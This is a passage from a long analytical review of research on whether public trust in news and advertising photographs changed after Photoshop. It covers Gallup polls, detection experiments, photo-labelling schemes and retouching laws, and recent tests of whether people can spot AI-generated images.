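| May 2003 | 36% | 62% | 2% |

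From June 1985 to February 2003, the share of people who thought the press got the facts straight fell from 55% to 39%. This understates the change because more people gave an opinion in 2003. Among those who gave one, the share fell from 62% to 40%.

Most of the fall came too late for Photoshop to be an obvious cause. In July 1998, eight years after its release and four after the Simpson cover, 50% still thought the press accurate, the same as in August 1985 and only four points below the 1989 figure. Fahmy and colleagues write that public confidence in the media fell sharply in the 1990s. There may be such a decline in answers to other questions, but there isn't in answers to this one, at least up to 1998. The series has no polls between 1989 and 1998, so accuracy ratings could have dipped after the Simpson cover and recovered before the 1998 poll.

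The fall to 32% came in the poll of December 2000, during the dispute over who had won Florida in the presidential election. Gallup had also begun to vary the order in which interviewers read out the two answers, after always putting the favourable one first, and this may have moved the figures somewhat. By February 2003 the share had risen by seven points, although photo-editing software had not become less common. The share had also risen by 14 points between August 1988 and August 1989, before Photoshop was released.

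In February and May 2003, Gallup asked whether the press was accurate, shortly before and after the most famous firing of a news photographer in this period. The Los Angeles Times told its readers about Brian Walski's composite photograph at the start of April, and a month later the New York Times reporter Jayson Blair resigned for inventing and plagiarising stories. The share who thought the press accurate fell by three points between the two polls, which is within the margin of error. When asked about the Blair scandal, 39% said they had not followed it at all. Few people are likely to have followed the Walski affair more closely, and those who never heard of it could not have lost trust because of it.

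This evidence doesn't rule out an effect from photo editing. A slow loss of trust in pictures could have contributed a point or two, masked by the effects of larger events. But the question was about stories and reports, so respondents could have been thinking of election coverage, political bias or a misspelt name.

Distrust of the press may also lead people to assume that it doctors its pictures. In Stavchansky's online sample, students' opinions of government officials accounted for about 19% of the variation in their ratings of television news, while having seen the video about editing accounted for about 0.3%. The first figure is only a correlation and doesn't show that disliking politicians makes anyone distrust the news, but it does suggest that students who called television news unreliable were probably not thinking mainly about video editing.

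To isolate the effect of photo editing, a pollster would have needed to ask about trust in photographs as well as stories, before and after a scandal, and record who had heard of it. If trust in photographs had fallen among people who knew about Walski's composite but held steady among those who didn't, the composite would have been a likely cause.

### The missing survey of trust in photographs

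Trust in photographs has no known equivalent of the Gallup series, so nobody can say whether it fell after Photoshop, or how fast.

The academic studies can't show how trust changed over time. Vernon asked about news photography, Gosen and Greer about a single picture, and Stavchansky about television news. They also used different scales and surveyed different kinds of people. If a student in Texas in 2007 sounds more doubtful than a newspaper reader in Nevada in 2001, the six years between them are only one of many possible reasons.

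A later Pew poll is more relevant, but it was about confusion rather than trust. Yello's *How should we fact check visual misinformation* reports that 90% of US adults thought altered videos and images caused at least some confusion about current events, and that 61% thought it was too much to ask the average American to recognise them. These are mostly opinions about other people, so someone could give both answers while being confident they could spot a fake themselves and believing the photographs they saw.

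Oriez's survey would be the most useful one to repeat because it had a random sample and asked readers both how far they trusted the pictures in a particular newspaper and how often they thought the paper altered them. Putting the same questions to a new sample of that newspaper's readers would show whether they had become more suspicious since 2009. Comparing the answers with a count of the pictures the paper had actually altered would also show whether readers' beliefs had become more accurate.

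## How well viewers could tell altered photographs from originals

Surveys recorded what readers thought of altered photographs, but not whether they could recognise one. In 2017, 27 years after Photoshop went on sale, psychologists published the first tests of this that used pictures of everyday scenes. Without a similar test from 1990, we can't calculate how much viewers had improved. But the experiments give a fair idea of how well viewers could spot altered photographs before AI-generated images became common, and whether people with more editing experience did better.

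### Detecting and locating edits

Sophie Nightingale, Kimberley Wade and Derrick Watson of the University of Warwick reported two online experiments in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* Each participant judged ten photographs, five of them altered, with no time limit. To alter a photograph, Nightingale airbrushed faces, added or removed objects, bent part of a building or tree out of line, changed shadows, or did all of these.

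In one experiment, 707 people correctly classified 66% of the photographs, which the researchers had found through Google. Guessing would have given 50%. Someone could have edited some of the "originals" before the researchers found them, so a few answers marked wrong may have been right. Nightingale took the photographs for the other experiment herself, and 659 people classified 62% of them correctly.

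In *Investigating age-related differences in ability to distinguish between original and manipulated images* (2022), Nightingale, Wade and Watson tested 15,873 more people on the photographs that Nightingale had taken. About half of them first watched a 66-second video explaining the kinds of edit. In the table, a higher d' means that viewers were better at telling altered photographs from originals, and a negative c means that they tended to answer "altered". Both measures are averages of individual scores, so they can't be calculated exactly from the percentages.

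| Viewers | Altered photographs called altered | Originals called altered | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, photographs from Google | 60% | 28% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 2017, Nightingale's photographs | 65% | 42% | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| 2022, aged 15–30, no video | 67% | 47% | 0.56 | −0.20 |
| 2022, aged 15–30, video | 71% | 48% | 0.67 | −0.28 |
| 2022, aged 60–75, no video | 65% | 51% | 0.43 | −0.23 |
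| 2022, aged 60–75, video | 69% | 54% | 0.47 | −0.34 |

The video made younger viewers slightly better at telling altered photographs from originals. Older viewers' gain in d', a measure of that ability, was small enough to be due to chance, but they clearly became more suspicious. After watching the video, they called more than half of the untouched photographs altered.

The people who judged Nightingale's photographs in 2017 were 25 on average, much like the youngest group in the later study. Comparing them with the members of that group who saw no video comes close to repeating the 2017 test to see whether viewers had changed. Both groups were equally good at telling altered photographs from originals, but the later group wrongly rejected 47% of the originals, up from 42%. However, the researchers had recruited the later group through a press release about the 2017 results, so many of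 its members had probably just read that people miss fakes. That news may have made them more suspicious without making them better at the task, or suspicious people may have been more likely to volunteer.

Viewers who correctly call a photograph altered don't always see what changed. In the 2017 experiment with Nightingale's photographs, participants also had to click on the part they thought had been edited, even if they had called the picture original. They recognised and located the edit in about 46% of the altered photographs. In another 18% they correctly said "altered" but clicked on the wrong place, so some of their correct answers probably came from luck or general suspicion.

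In Nightingale's photographs, physically impossible edits, such as a shadow falling the wrong way, were no easier to catch than plausible ones, though the researchers had expected them to be. People noticed an edit more often the more it changed the picture's colour and brightness, with a correlation of 0.80. A forger who changed little could therefore expect to fool most people.

### How people judged pictures online

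Kasra, Shen and O'Brien's *Seeing Is Believing* (2016) tested fake pictures with captions and publishers, which Nightingale's photographs lacked. They showed eleven pictures to focus groups at universities in California and Texas, in mock-ups of social media posts and e-mails from senders such as the BBC or an unknown user. In discussion, participants based their arguments mainly on the source and the caption, and rarely mentioned light or shadows. People who wanted to reject a picture then looked for evidence against it, and often pointed to parts that nobody had altered.

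Many viewers who could find nothing wrong with a picture decided that the post had attached a false story to a real photograph. They were wrong about these pictures, but the guess was sensible because a false caption takes less work than a forgery.

The same three researchers and several colleagues then ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Fake images* (Shen, Kasra and colleagues, 2019). They showed each of 3,476 online workers one of six fakes and asked how credible it was, from 1 to 7. They randomly varied the apparent source, so the same picture might appear to come from the New York Times, the website BuzzFeed, Bill Gates or an unknown person. They also varied the number of likes and who had shared the post. None of these changes measurably affected the credibility ratings.

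At face value, the result conflicts with Habgood-Coote's view that belief in photographs rests on trust in the people who publish them, and with what the focus groups said they relied on. But the workers earned 25 cents each, and the researchers didn't check whether they had noticed the source. The researchers suspect many hadn't. Some of the fakes, including one of a mouse with a cat's head, were also too implausible for any newspaper's name to make them believable. The experiment is better evidence that people scrolling quickly may overlook the source than that they don't care about it when they see it.

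The two research teams interpreted similar results differently, with both average ratings about 42% of the way up their scales. The focus groups' confidence that the fakes were authentic averaged 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Kasra and colleagues concluded that people perform poorly. The online workers' ratings averaged 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and Shen and colleagues concluded that the workers could be "discerning consumers of digital images".

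UC Davis announced in a press release, *Fake or Real?*, that most people had correctly identified the fakes. The experiment included no authentic photographs, so it can't show whether participants recognised the fakes or were sceptical of pictures in general. Shen and colleagues admit this but argue that scepticism is a good start, which is true only if enough of the pictures people see are fake.

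They also report that photo-editing experience and internet skill "greatly impact" people's judgements. People with more of either rated the fakes as less credible, but the correlations were only −0.11 and −0.05. Editing experience therefore accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings, and internet skill for about 0.25%. Ratings depended far more on which picture people saw, averaging 1.8 for the mouse and 4.7 for a collapsed bridge.

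### Practice without feedback

In the 2017 experiments, people who took photographs at least weekly were no better at spotting edits than those who took them less often. People interested in photography caught slightly more of the edits in Nightingale's own photographs, but not in the ones from Google. These results give little support to the idea that living with Photoshop taught people to spot edits, because those who handled photographs most should then have done best.

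Professionals could not always tell by looking, either. Lehmuskallio, Häkkinen and Seppänen (2019), in *Photorealistic computer-generated images are difficult to distinguish from digital photographs*, asked 20 photographers and photo editors in Finland to sort 37 landscapes into photographs and images made with 3D rendering software. They got 55% right, and the best of them made ten mistakes. The researchers had chosen the images because they themselves found them hard to tell apart, so the professionals would presumably have done better with a typical selection.

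Viewers also tended to look for the wrong things. In 1994 Mitchell had advised them to check shadows, and this was the most common strategy people reported in the 2022 study, but those who used it did no better than those who didn't. People who said they had looked for mismatched colour and brightness did somewhat better, without being more suspicious, and so did the few who had looked for repeated patterns. Repetition had exposed the altered photographs by Brian Walski and Adnan Hajj.

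Shadows can reveal that a photograph has been faked. In 2016 an Indian couple offered photographs as proof that they had climbed Everest. The time stamp was 6.25 in the morning, but the shadows suggested a time closer to noon, and the Nepalese government eventually banned the couple from mountaineering there for ten years. Nightingale, Wade and colleagues describe the case in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (2019), where they also tested how well ordinary viewers spot inconsistent shadows. They showed 102 people computer-generated street scenes, pointed out one lamppost and asked whether its shadow was consistent with the others. Even when told where to look, people noticed only 46% of the wrong shadows, and they rejected 25% of the correct ones.

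One likely reason for the lack of progress is that people seldom find out when they are wrong. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*, had 268 people judge 32 pictures, half of them altered with ordinary photo-editing techniques. People who were told after each picture whether they had been right got 22 right on average, compared with 18 for those who received no feedback, and they were ahead within the first four pictures. Adding short lessons on editing techniques made no further difference.

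The feedback may partly have taught people the habits of the one online forum that supplied all the pictures, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement lasted. But the improvement came from less practice than most people get in a day online. Someone who believes a retouched picture in a magazine usually never learns of the mistake, so decades of seeing such pictures could easily have taught them very little.

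### "Original" as the default answer

Emily Shriver, a graduate student at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), ran a test that was closer to ordinary viewing. She asked 1,919 people to judge news photographs on their phones by first impression. She recruited them through social media, by word of mouth and at the New York State Fair, according to RIT's *Student Research Reveals Public Struggles with Identifying Edited News Images*. They could call a picture original, enhanced (improved in appearance without changing its content) or manipulated (with something added, removed or significantly changed).

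Viewers classified 36% of the pictures correctly. Guessing would have scored 33% if there were equal numbers of each kind. RIT's *Graduate student's research in identifying image manipulation* reports that nobody who judged all 164 pictures got more than half right. People were best at noticing added content and worst at noticing removed content, the kind of alteration Narciso Contreras had made.

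Viewers leaned towards "original", which made up 53.9% of their answers, compared with 30.1% for "enhanced" and 16.0% for "manipulated". The size of this lean depends on how many of the pictures really were original, but the low score suggests that originals were a minority. If the set had been half original, a quarter enhanced and a quarter manipulated, viewers giving the three answers at random, at the same rates as above, would have scored 38%.

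RIT also reports that most people were sceptical of news images, which is compatible with their answers. They often suspected that someone had touched up a photograph, but 84% of the time they accepted that it showed what had been in front of the camera. Buyers of retouched portraits in the 1890s seem to have believed something similar.

General scepticism about photographs also had little effect on how participants judged individual pictures in the 2017 experiments. Some participants believed that more than 70% of the photographs they saw in everyday life were altered. They were only slightly more likely than the others to call a given picture altered, and the difference could have been due to chance. Gallup similarly found that people could distrust the press in general while thinking that it had accurately covered events they knew about.

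Other results are consistent with the public being quick to doubt photographs once someone raised the subject. Viewers leaned towards "real" with the photographs from Google, but slightly towards "altered" with Nightingale's own, when everyone had to search for an edit. The researchers suggest that searching made people more careful, and point out that they spent an average of 14 seconds longer on each picture. But the median time fell by 6 seconds, so a few very slow participants must have raised the average. Being told to find an edit may simply have implied that there was one. The two sets of photographs also differed, which alone could explain the change.

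Half the pictures in Nightingale's tests were altered, which makes suspicion look more useful than it would be with a newspaper. If 50 of 1,000 news photographs were altered, viewers who did as well as those in Nightingale's 2017 tests would catch 32 or 33 of the fakes but also reject 399 genuine pictures. Treating all 1,000 as real would be much more accurate, with only 50 errors, so people who took photographs as real by default in the 2010s hadn't necessarily failed to adjust to Photoshop. The true share of altered pictures is unknown. In a survey that Nightingale and her co-authors cite, a quarter of photojournalists admitted altering content at least sometimes, but that figure doesn't show what share of photographs were altered.

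The tests also left out the most useful evidence, a photograph's source and other pictures of the same event, which Shriver recommends checking. Readers could check both for Time's O.J. Simpson cover, but Shriver's participants had only the picture and a first impression. The experiments therefore probably understate what a determined reader could discover. Those that gave people time to search also make people seem more careful than they are when they look at pictures on a phone.

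### Effects on memory and belief

Failing to spot a fake can change what people think happened. In *Changing History* (2007), the memory study that Live Science reported, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus showed people either real or doctored photographs of the 1989 protest in Tiananmen Square and a peaceful 2003 march in Rome. People who saw the doctored Tiananmen picture estimated that there were more protesters. Those who saw the doctored Rome picture, which suggested unrest, remembered more violence, damage and injuries, and were less inclined to join future protests. The doctored pictures affected both younger and older adults.

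In *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, the psychologist Robert Nash tested whether doctored photographs influence people even when they recognise them as fake. He used pictures of the 2012 Olympic torch relay and the 2011 royal wedding in London. Both events had passed with little trouble, but he had an artist add protesters and police to the pictures. Some participants saw a convincing fake. Others saw an obvious one, which either had a note saying that it was "Photoshopped" or contained deliberate mistakes, such as a police motorcycle with no front wheel.

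Nash then asked how many of every thousand spectators had come to protest. The table gives the median answers.

| Experiment | Genuine photograph | Convincing fake | Obvious fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch relay, fake with a note | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, clumsy fake | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, clumsier fake | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Across the three experiments, convincing fakes raised the estimates by about 0.7 standard deviations and obvious ones by about 0.5. The medians in the bottom row do not show that the rise was smaller among people who saw the clumsier fake. Nash concludes that making a fake obvious did not reliably weaken its effect. That is fair, but his data are consistent with anything from no reduction to a reduction of more than half, so recognising the fake may well have reduced the effect somewhat.

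He suggests that pictures of protesters made the idea of a protest feel familiar, or reminded people of unrest they had seen elsewhere. Some participants may also have been reasoning sensibly from poor evidence. The note didn't describe the alteration, and the press had speculated about protests before both events, so a viewer could have concluded that the picture exaggerated a real demonstration.

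Both kinds of fake raised estimates of the number of arrests, but neither reliably changed people's opinion of the royal wedding or their willingness to attend or protest at a similar event. Nash, like Sacchi and colleagues, questioned people only moments after showing them the pictures, so these experiments can't show whether the false beliefs lasted.

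## Labels on altered pictures in magazines and advertising

Publishers can use notes like the one on Robert Nash's "Photoshopped" picture to save readers from having to spot alterations themselves. They can mark either altered pictures or those that stay within an agreed limit on alteration. Either way, readers still have to decide what to make of a picture with no mark.

### Photo illustrations and composite captions

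Publishers have mostly chosen to mark altered pictures. In the 1920s, the Evening Graphic captioned its faked scenes "composograph". According to American Heritage's *What do you do if there's no photographer around*, the Graphic's editors claimed that these captions honoured the paper's slogan, "Nothing but the Truth", but the captions did so only for readers who knew what the invented word meant. By the 1990s the usual labels were "photo illustration" or "composite", which are clearer, but readers still had to notice them.

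New York Newsday's front page of 16 February 1994 carried a composite picture of Tonya Harding and Nancy Kerrigan, with an accurate caption that was easy to miss. Frank describes a banner headline, "Fire on Ice", above smaller type saying the skaters were "to Meet at Practice" and a caption in even smaller type saying they "appear to skate together in this New York Newsday composite illustration". The editors had approved the page because they thought this explanation made it honest. Anyone who read all of it would have known that the meeting hadn't happened yet, but people passing a newsstand would have seen the picture first and perhaps nothing else, which alarmed the paper's editor the next morning.

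Time also put the two skaters together on a cover that year. The credit on the contents page began with the word "Photomontage" and named the photographer of each half (Time (1994)). A few months later, Time also put the credit for its darkened portrait of O.J. Simpson on the contents page.

### Symbols for unaltered photographs

Fred Ritchin, a professor of photography at New York University, wanted a mark that readers would recognise without reading a caption. After National Geographic moved the pyramids in a photograph, he wrote about digital alteration in the New York Times Magazine and expected photographers to demand a labelling system. But he told Estes (2019), in *Reframe*, that he received only three letters, including one from a literary agent who wanted to represent him and one from four men who had cancelled their subscriptions to National Geographic.

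In 1994 Ritchin designed a symbol himself. *If you Mac it, mark it*, a page by the London Freelance Branch of Britain's National Union of Journalists, explains that his group began with twelve categories of picture. One was for photo opportunities, where a politician manipulates the photographer and the image needs no altering. After considering how picture desks work, the group reduced these to two: genuine photographs, which could include colour-balanced ones, and everything else. The union's own working group had proposed three categories that year, separating retouched photographs from composites.

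Ritchin's symbol was a circle inside a square, a simple drawing of a camera. Editors were supposed to put a crossed-out version on manipulated pictures whenever readers might be unsure. Photographers could use the plain version to vouch for unmanipulated pictures.

On the web, the symbol had to be fairly large or the corners of the square disappeared. Half a year also passed before anyone told the union that the plain version was already a laundry symbol in Europe. The union first thought it meant that a garment could be dry-cleaned, then corrected this to tumble-dried. It tried drawing an alternative, but the opposite of that one turned out to be the CBS News logo.

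On its page, the union jokingly promises "dreadful retribution" for anyone who puts the genuine-photo symbol on a manipulated picture. But readers have little reason to trust a symbol that anyone can download unless somebody punishes cheats. An American photographers' society and the Italian magazine Airone adopted Ritchin's icon, but he told Estes that it "never really caught on in a big way".

He later suggested a thicker frame for "non-fiction" photographs, meaning those with no manipulation beyond modest dodging and burning. According to Prison Photography (2009), he also wanted captions to identify staged events, ideally with a second picture taken from another position to show the staging.

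Scott Fosdick and Shahira Fahmy, who both taught journalism, proposed "photation marks" for photographs. An editor could not alter a photograph inside these marks beyond minimal work such as colour correction, just as a writer may not change the words inside quotation marks. In *Epistemic Honesty and the Default Assumption that Photos are True* (2007), they object that most magazine editors rely on readers to assume that an unlabelled photograph has not been significantly altered. They think this encourages the mistaken belief that photographs are natural and truthful until somebody alters them.

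### What a missing label means

Fosdick and Fahmy also argued, in an earlier paper that Fahmy and colleagues summarise, that labelling only altered pictures is unfair to the most extraordinary photographs. A reader who sees an astonishing picture assumes it is fake and checks the caption for the words "photo illustration". When the words aren't there, the reader looks again and is impressed, but by then the photograph can no longer astonish. Ritchin told Estes about a photographer who had posed models on top of New York buildings, sometimes in high winds, and whose friends complimented him on his Photoshop skills when he showed them a draft of his book.

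Readers can also be misled if they assume that a picture without a label is unaltered. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, newspapers around the world ran a photograph by Pablo Torres Guerrero of El País that showed part of a human body in the foreground. Some editors printed it unchanged, while many others removed or obscured the body part, usually without telling readers. Without another version to compare, a reader could not have known whether an unlabelled copy had been altered.

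If a magazine prints 100 photographs, 20 of them altered, and labels only five of the altered ones, readers who assume that every unlabelled picture is unaltered will be wrong about 15. If it instead marks unaltered pictures, but only 40 of the 80, readers who assume that every unmarked picture is altered will be wrong about 40. Inconsistent labels can therefore move readers' beliefs further from the truth, making them too trusting when the labels are for altered pictures and too suspicious when they are for unaltered ones. In the second case, readers can still rely on the pictures that are marked.

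### The 2003 survey of magazine editors

In September 2003 Fahmy and colleagues e-mailed a questionnaire to 765 members of the American Society of Magazine Editors, of whom 210 responded. They showed the editors a mock-up of a page with photation marks. The editors rated five ways of informing readers, from 0 (extremely negative) to 10 (extremely positive).

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The words "photo illustration" beside altered pictures only | 6.46 |
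| No label, only the publication's reputation | 6.27 |
| An icon on altered pictures | 4.82 |
| Photation marks on unaltered pictures | 4.69 |
| An icon on unaltered pictures | 4.40 |

Fahmy and colleagues conclude that editors saw no need for photation marks. But the editors rated an icon for altered pictures only 0.13 points better, a difference that could easily be chance with 210 people and widely scattered ratings. The editors seem to have objected mainly to new symbols, since the two methods they preferred were already in use at magazines. One editor predicted that readers would not understand photation marks "for many generations", which may be right, but the survey didn't test the marks on readers.

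Many of the editors also had little reason to care. Only 7% worked for news or finance magazines, while 40% worked for magazines about fashion, homes or lifestyle. One wrote that photation marks might be needed in newsmagazines but would have "no bearing" on a cover picture of a lovely cake. On a separate scale from 0 to 10, the editors' willingness to remove distractions from a picture averaged 5.5, the same as their willingness to dodge and burn it. Of the two, the Associated Press allowed only dodging and burning.

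Relying on a magazine's reputation, a form of source-based trust, can work when readers know its standards, but standards varied widely between magazines. Editors of news and finance magazines were the least willing to alter pictures, averaging 3.64 on a combined scale, compared with 5.53 for editors of fashion, home and lifestyle magazines. Someone who read both kinds would have needed to judge their pictures by different rules.

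### Laws on retouched bodies in advertising

Governments first required labels in advertising, where pictures edited to make models look thinner raised worries about eating disorders. Israel passed the first such law on 19 March 2012, and it took effect on 1 January 2013. Under the Knesset's *Law for Restricting Weight in the Modeling Industry* (2012), anyone paid to produce an advertisement must add a notice if they used editing software to make a person's body look narrower. The notice must be prominent and cover at least 7% of the advertisement, and the advertiser may not show the advertisement without it. The producer must also keep the original photographs.

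The law covers print, electronic and other media. It exempts advertisements not aimed at the Israeli public, and non-commercial ones if the advertiser can prove a clear public interest. It also requires adult models to have a recent doctor's certificate showing a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 18.5. It sets no penalty for breaking any of these rules.

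The law's supporters originally wanted to ban digital slimming, but gave up the ban after negotiating with the industry minister, according to Gutreich (2017) in *Implementation and Enforcement of the Law for Restricting Weight*, a report by the Israeli parliament's research centre. An early version of the bill included fines, a later version replaced them with class actions, and the final law had neither.

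Four years after the law took effect, Gutreich found almost no sign of compliance. Students at a college in Herzliya looked through the catalogues and websites of dozens of companies and found no notice that met the law's requirements. The newspaper group Yediot Aharonot had never come across one, and the Jerusalem Post group rarely did. These checks don't prove that advertisers were breaking the law, because, as Gutreich points out, nobody can tell from an unlabelled advertisement whether the picture was edited to make the model look thinner. But it seems unlikely that dozens of companies had all stopped making such edits.

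The economy ministry, which had inherited the law, had appointed nobody to enforce it and argued that the job belonged to another ministry. The health ministry replied that enforcement was a commercial matter. The broadcasting regulator looked into 11 complaints about seven advertisements and found that all seven complied.

"The problem with the Israeli law is that there's no punishment," the photographer Adi Barkan, who helped start the campaign for it, told The Business of Fashion. In February 2022 a committee of ministers backed a stronger version (Swissa, 2022, *Israel's 'Photoshop law' declares war on 'silent plague of eating disorders'*). A later Knesset bill proposed criminal offences, with the fines going to a fund to prevent and treat eating disorders. It would also require the minister to report to parliament every year on inspections, indictments and convictions.

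France included penalties from the start. Its law of 26 January 2016 requires the words "Photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) on commercial photographs of models if someone has used software to make their figures thinner or thicker. The fine is €37,500, or up to 30% of the spending on the advertisement if that is more, according to French Business Law's *Article L2133-2 of the French Public Health Code*. An earlier bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, would have allowed fines of up to 50% and covered photographs of anyone, not only models.

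The French law was supposed to take effect by 1 January 2017, but the government issued the necessary decree only that May, and labelling became mandatory on 1 October (CMS's *La mention « photographie retouchée » obligatoire à partir du 1er octobre 2017*). The requirement applies to posters, online advertising, the press, mailings and printed advertisements (French Business Law's *Article R2133-4 of the French Public Health Code*). On the day it took effect, the picture agency Getty Images went further than labelling and banned photographs retouched to make models' bodies look thinner or larger (Terms.Law's *New French Law Requires Photoshopped Model Photos Disclosures*, 2017). It is unclear how many French advertisers have added the label.

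Norway followed with a labelling duty in July 2022 that also covers retouched skin and paid posts by influencers.

Neither the Israeli nor the French law applies to smoothed skin, whitened teeth or a magazine's own pictures. Under either law, Newsweek could still improve the teeth of someone on its cover, as it did with Bobbi McCaughey, an Iowa woman who had given birth to septuplets.

The first legal duty to disclose digital retouching came about 30 years after the practice became common among professional publishers and about 23 years after it reached owners of personal computers. The first interval starts in 1983, when Scitex boasted in its annual report, quoted in Whole Earth Review, that leading magazines and fashion catalogues were using its systems. Scitex was advertising itself, so 1983 may be slightly early. The second interval starts with Photoshop's release in 1990. The first version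 could stretch and smudge a picture, but the tool for smoothly narrowing a waist came later, according to the NZ Herald.

Both figures run until Israel's labelling requirement took effect, although hardly anyone seems to have obeyed it. Counting until France introduced the first requirement backed by a fine adds nearly five years. None of these intervals measures how long the public took to stop believing fashion photographs. The politicians were trying to prevent eating disorders, and they might have acted at about the same time even if every reader had known about retouching since 1983.

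### Whether disclaimers protect viewers

Labelling laws are based on the idea that people will mind less about not looking like a model if they know the picture is retouched. Experiments give this idea little support. Anscomb (2023), in *#FILTERDROP*, reviews several and reports that, at best, written disclaimers tended to have no significant effect on the harm done by idealised pictures, whatever the size of the label. In some studies, reading that the pictures had been digitally enhanced made people feel worse about their own bodies and want more to look like the models.

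The psychologists Kristen Harrison and Veronica Hefner suggest that a disclaimer has little effect if people already assume the picture is retouched. If so, readers of fashion magazines had adjusted their beliefs long before governments required labels, and the labels gave them no new information. This would explain why some disclaimers have no effect, but not why others backfire.

A study by Belinda Bury and colleagues offers a possible reason for the backfiring. They compared a general warning of digital alteration with one that named the changes, such as trimming the model's arms and waist. People who read the specific warning looked more at those parts of the body, and those who looked more were more dissatisfied with their own bodies. This last link is a correlation, so people who already disliked their waists may have looked longer at the model's.

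The philosopher Anscomb thinks disclaimers fail because they change what viewers believe without changing what they see. A detailed photograph affects the eye and brain much as the person in it would, and this gives viewers a feeling of being face to face with that person. She calls this feeling "epistemic contact". A viewer can read and believe the disclaimer and still feel that she is looking at a real woman with the waist shown in the picture.

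Knowing about an alteration sometimes changes how a picture looks. Anscomb describes a 1937 photograph of Hitler with companions, from which someone removed Joseph Goebbels. Once viewers learn this, they can see a pale, slightly blurred patch where he stood, and the scene becomes less convincing. A professional who slims a model leaves no such patch. In focus groups run by Christine Lavrence and Carolina Cambre, people aged 18 to 30 generally believed that selfies were filtered, but still thought "she's so pretty" when they saw less obviously edited ones.

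This account fits Nash's finding that obvious fakes could still affect people's beliefs about an event. Anscomb concludes that viewers need to learn where to look for signs of editing, but she admits that airbrushing is the hardest alteration to detect and that some filters are almost invisible. Her proposal would probably help most with clumsy retouching.

Showing people the unretouched body may work better than labels. One study that Anscomb cites found that seeing natural pictures as well as idealised ones reduced the damage to women's satisfaction with their faces. Other studies found that videos of the retouching process helped, at least for a short time. Harrison and Hefner object that finding the original of every retouched picture isn't feasible. Israel's law partly solves this by requiring producers to keep the originals, though not to show them to anyone.

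In 2021, after a campaign by the make-up artist Sasha Louise Pallari, Britain's advertising regulator advised influencers and brands not to use filters when promoting beauty products if the filters were likely to exaggerate what the products could do. This applied even if the post mentioned the filter.

These studies mostly measured how people felt about their own bodies, so they can't show that labels fail to inform people. Someone may learn from a label that a picture is unreliable and still feel no better about their own body.

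### A forensic label on news pictures

Shen, Kasra and O'Brien (2021), in *This photograph has been altered*, tested whether a label changes belief in a news picture. They designed the "Picture-O-Meter", a dial that pointed to either "Altered" or "Un-altered", and tried it on 2,440 online workers in 2017. Each participant saw one of three pictures with a short caption, in a mock-up of a news or social media post. Some saw the dial beside the picture from the start, and others saw it only after rating the picture. The researchers attributed the dial's reading to experts, to software or to other people on the internet.

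On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw the "Altered" label rated the picture's credibility 1.16 points lower than a control group who saw no label. Those who saw "Un-altered" rated it about the same as the control group did. The researchers conclude that people assume news pictures are credible until someone persuades them otherwise.

That conclusion depends on a weak comparison. The control group consisted of 157 people from an earlier study, whereas the researchers recruited everyone else later and assigned them to the labels at random. The result was different among participants who rated the picture both before and after seeing a label. "Altered" lowered their ratings by 0.83 points, and "Un-altered" raised them by 0.33. If people had already assumed that the picture was authentic, the "Un-altered" label should have made little difference. The published averages also imply that the control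 group rated the pictures at about 3.7, slightly below the middle of the scale, which is too low to suggest that they assumed the pictures were real.

In both comparisons, ratings differed by about 1.2 points depending on which label people saw. That is a large effect for a label consisting of one word and a dial, especially since a picture's apparent source had made no measurable difference in the researchers' earlier experiment. The effect among ordinary readers would probably be smaller, because the researchers made everyone stay on the page with the picture for at least 30 seconds and excluded the 13% of labelled participants who couldn't correctly recall the label afterwards.

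People also believed the label without knowing much about who was behind it. Overall, labels credited to "other people on the internet" worked about as well as labels credited to experts. Labels credited to software were more persuasive when they came after the picture, while those credited to humans were more persuasive when they came with it. The researchers hadn't predicted this pattern, so it needs a repeat test.

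All three pictures in the experiment were fakes, so every "Un-altered" label was false. The researchers recommend that platforms adopt such labels because they are simple and effective, but participants who had rated a fake without a label found it more credible once the dial pointed to "Un-altered".

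## Trust in pictures since AI-generated images became common

Viewers would depend less on labels if they could recognise AI-generated images themselves, and for a while many could. Figures that Das published with the research group Epoch AI suggest that they are losing this ability. Viewers' accuracy was 71% for early Midjourney images but 54% for images from generators released since 2025, which Das describes as close to chance.

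### What viewers can still detect

For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people send to insurers and online shops, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had an AI model describe each one and gave the descriptions to six image generators. 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten generated pictures. Labelling 54% of the generated pictures as AI would amount to guessing only if participants also labelled about 54% of the real photographs as AI.

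Participants caught 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The paper calls the second result indistinguishable from chance. But participants also mistook 35.8% of real photographs for AI images, so they would have caught only about 36% of Google's images if they couldn't tell them from photographs. Their sensitivity (d') was about 0.3 for Google's images, slightly better than guessing, and 1.8 for Alibaba's.

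Adrien Pavão set a harder test in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*. He took captions from real photographs of men and women, ran each through Midjourney several times and kept the most realistic results. His 165 users correctly identified images as real or AI-generated 54% of the time. Pavão argues that choosing the best images is fair because people who post fakes do the same. His users came largely through his own networks and probably knew more about AI than most people, so the public might do worse.

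*Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?*, a study by the market-research firm Conjointly, tested consumers on seven pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one generated image of a similar scene. They recognised 51% of the photographs and 48% of the generated images, about what they would have got by guessing.

The table compares these tests with *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, a 2025 study of 192 people in which one group judged everyday scenes and another judged news scenes such as wars and disasters. The values of d' and c are calculated from each study's overall percentages. A higher d' means better discernment, and a positive c means a lean towards answering "real".

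| Pictures | AI images called AI | Real photographs called AI | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer test, 2024 | 48% | 49% | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Everyday scenes, 2025 | 51% | 21% | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| News scenes, 2025 | 33% | 24% | 0.27 | 0.58 |
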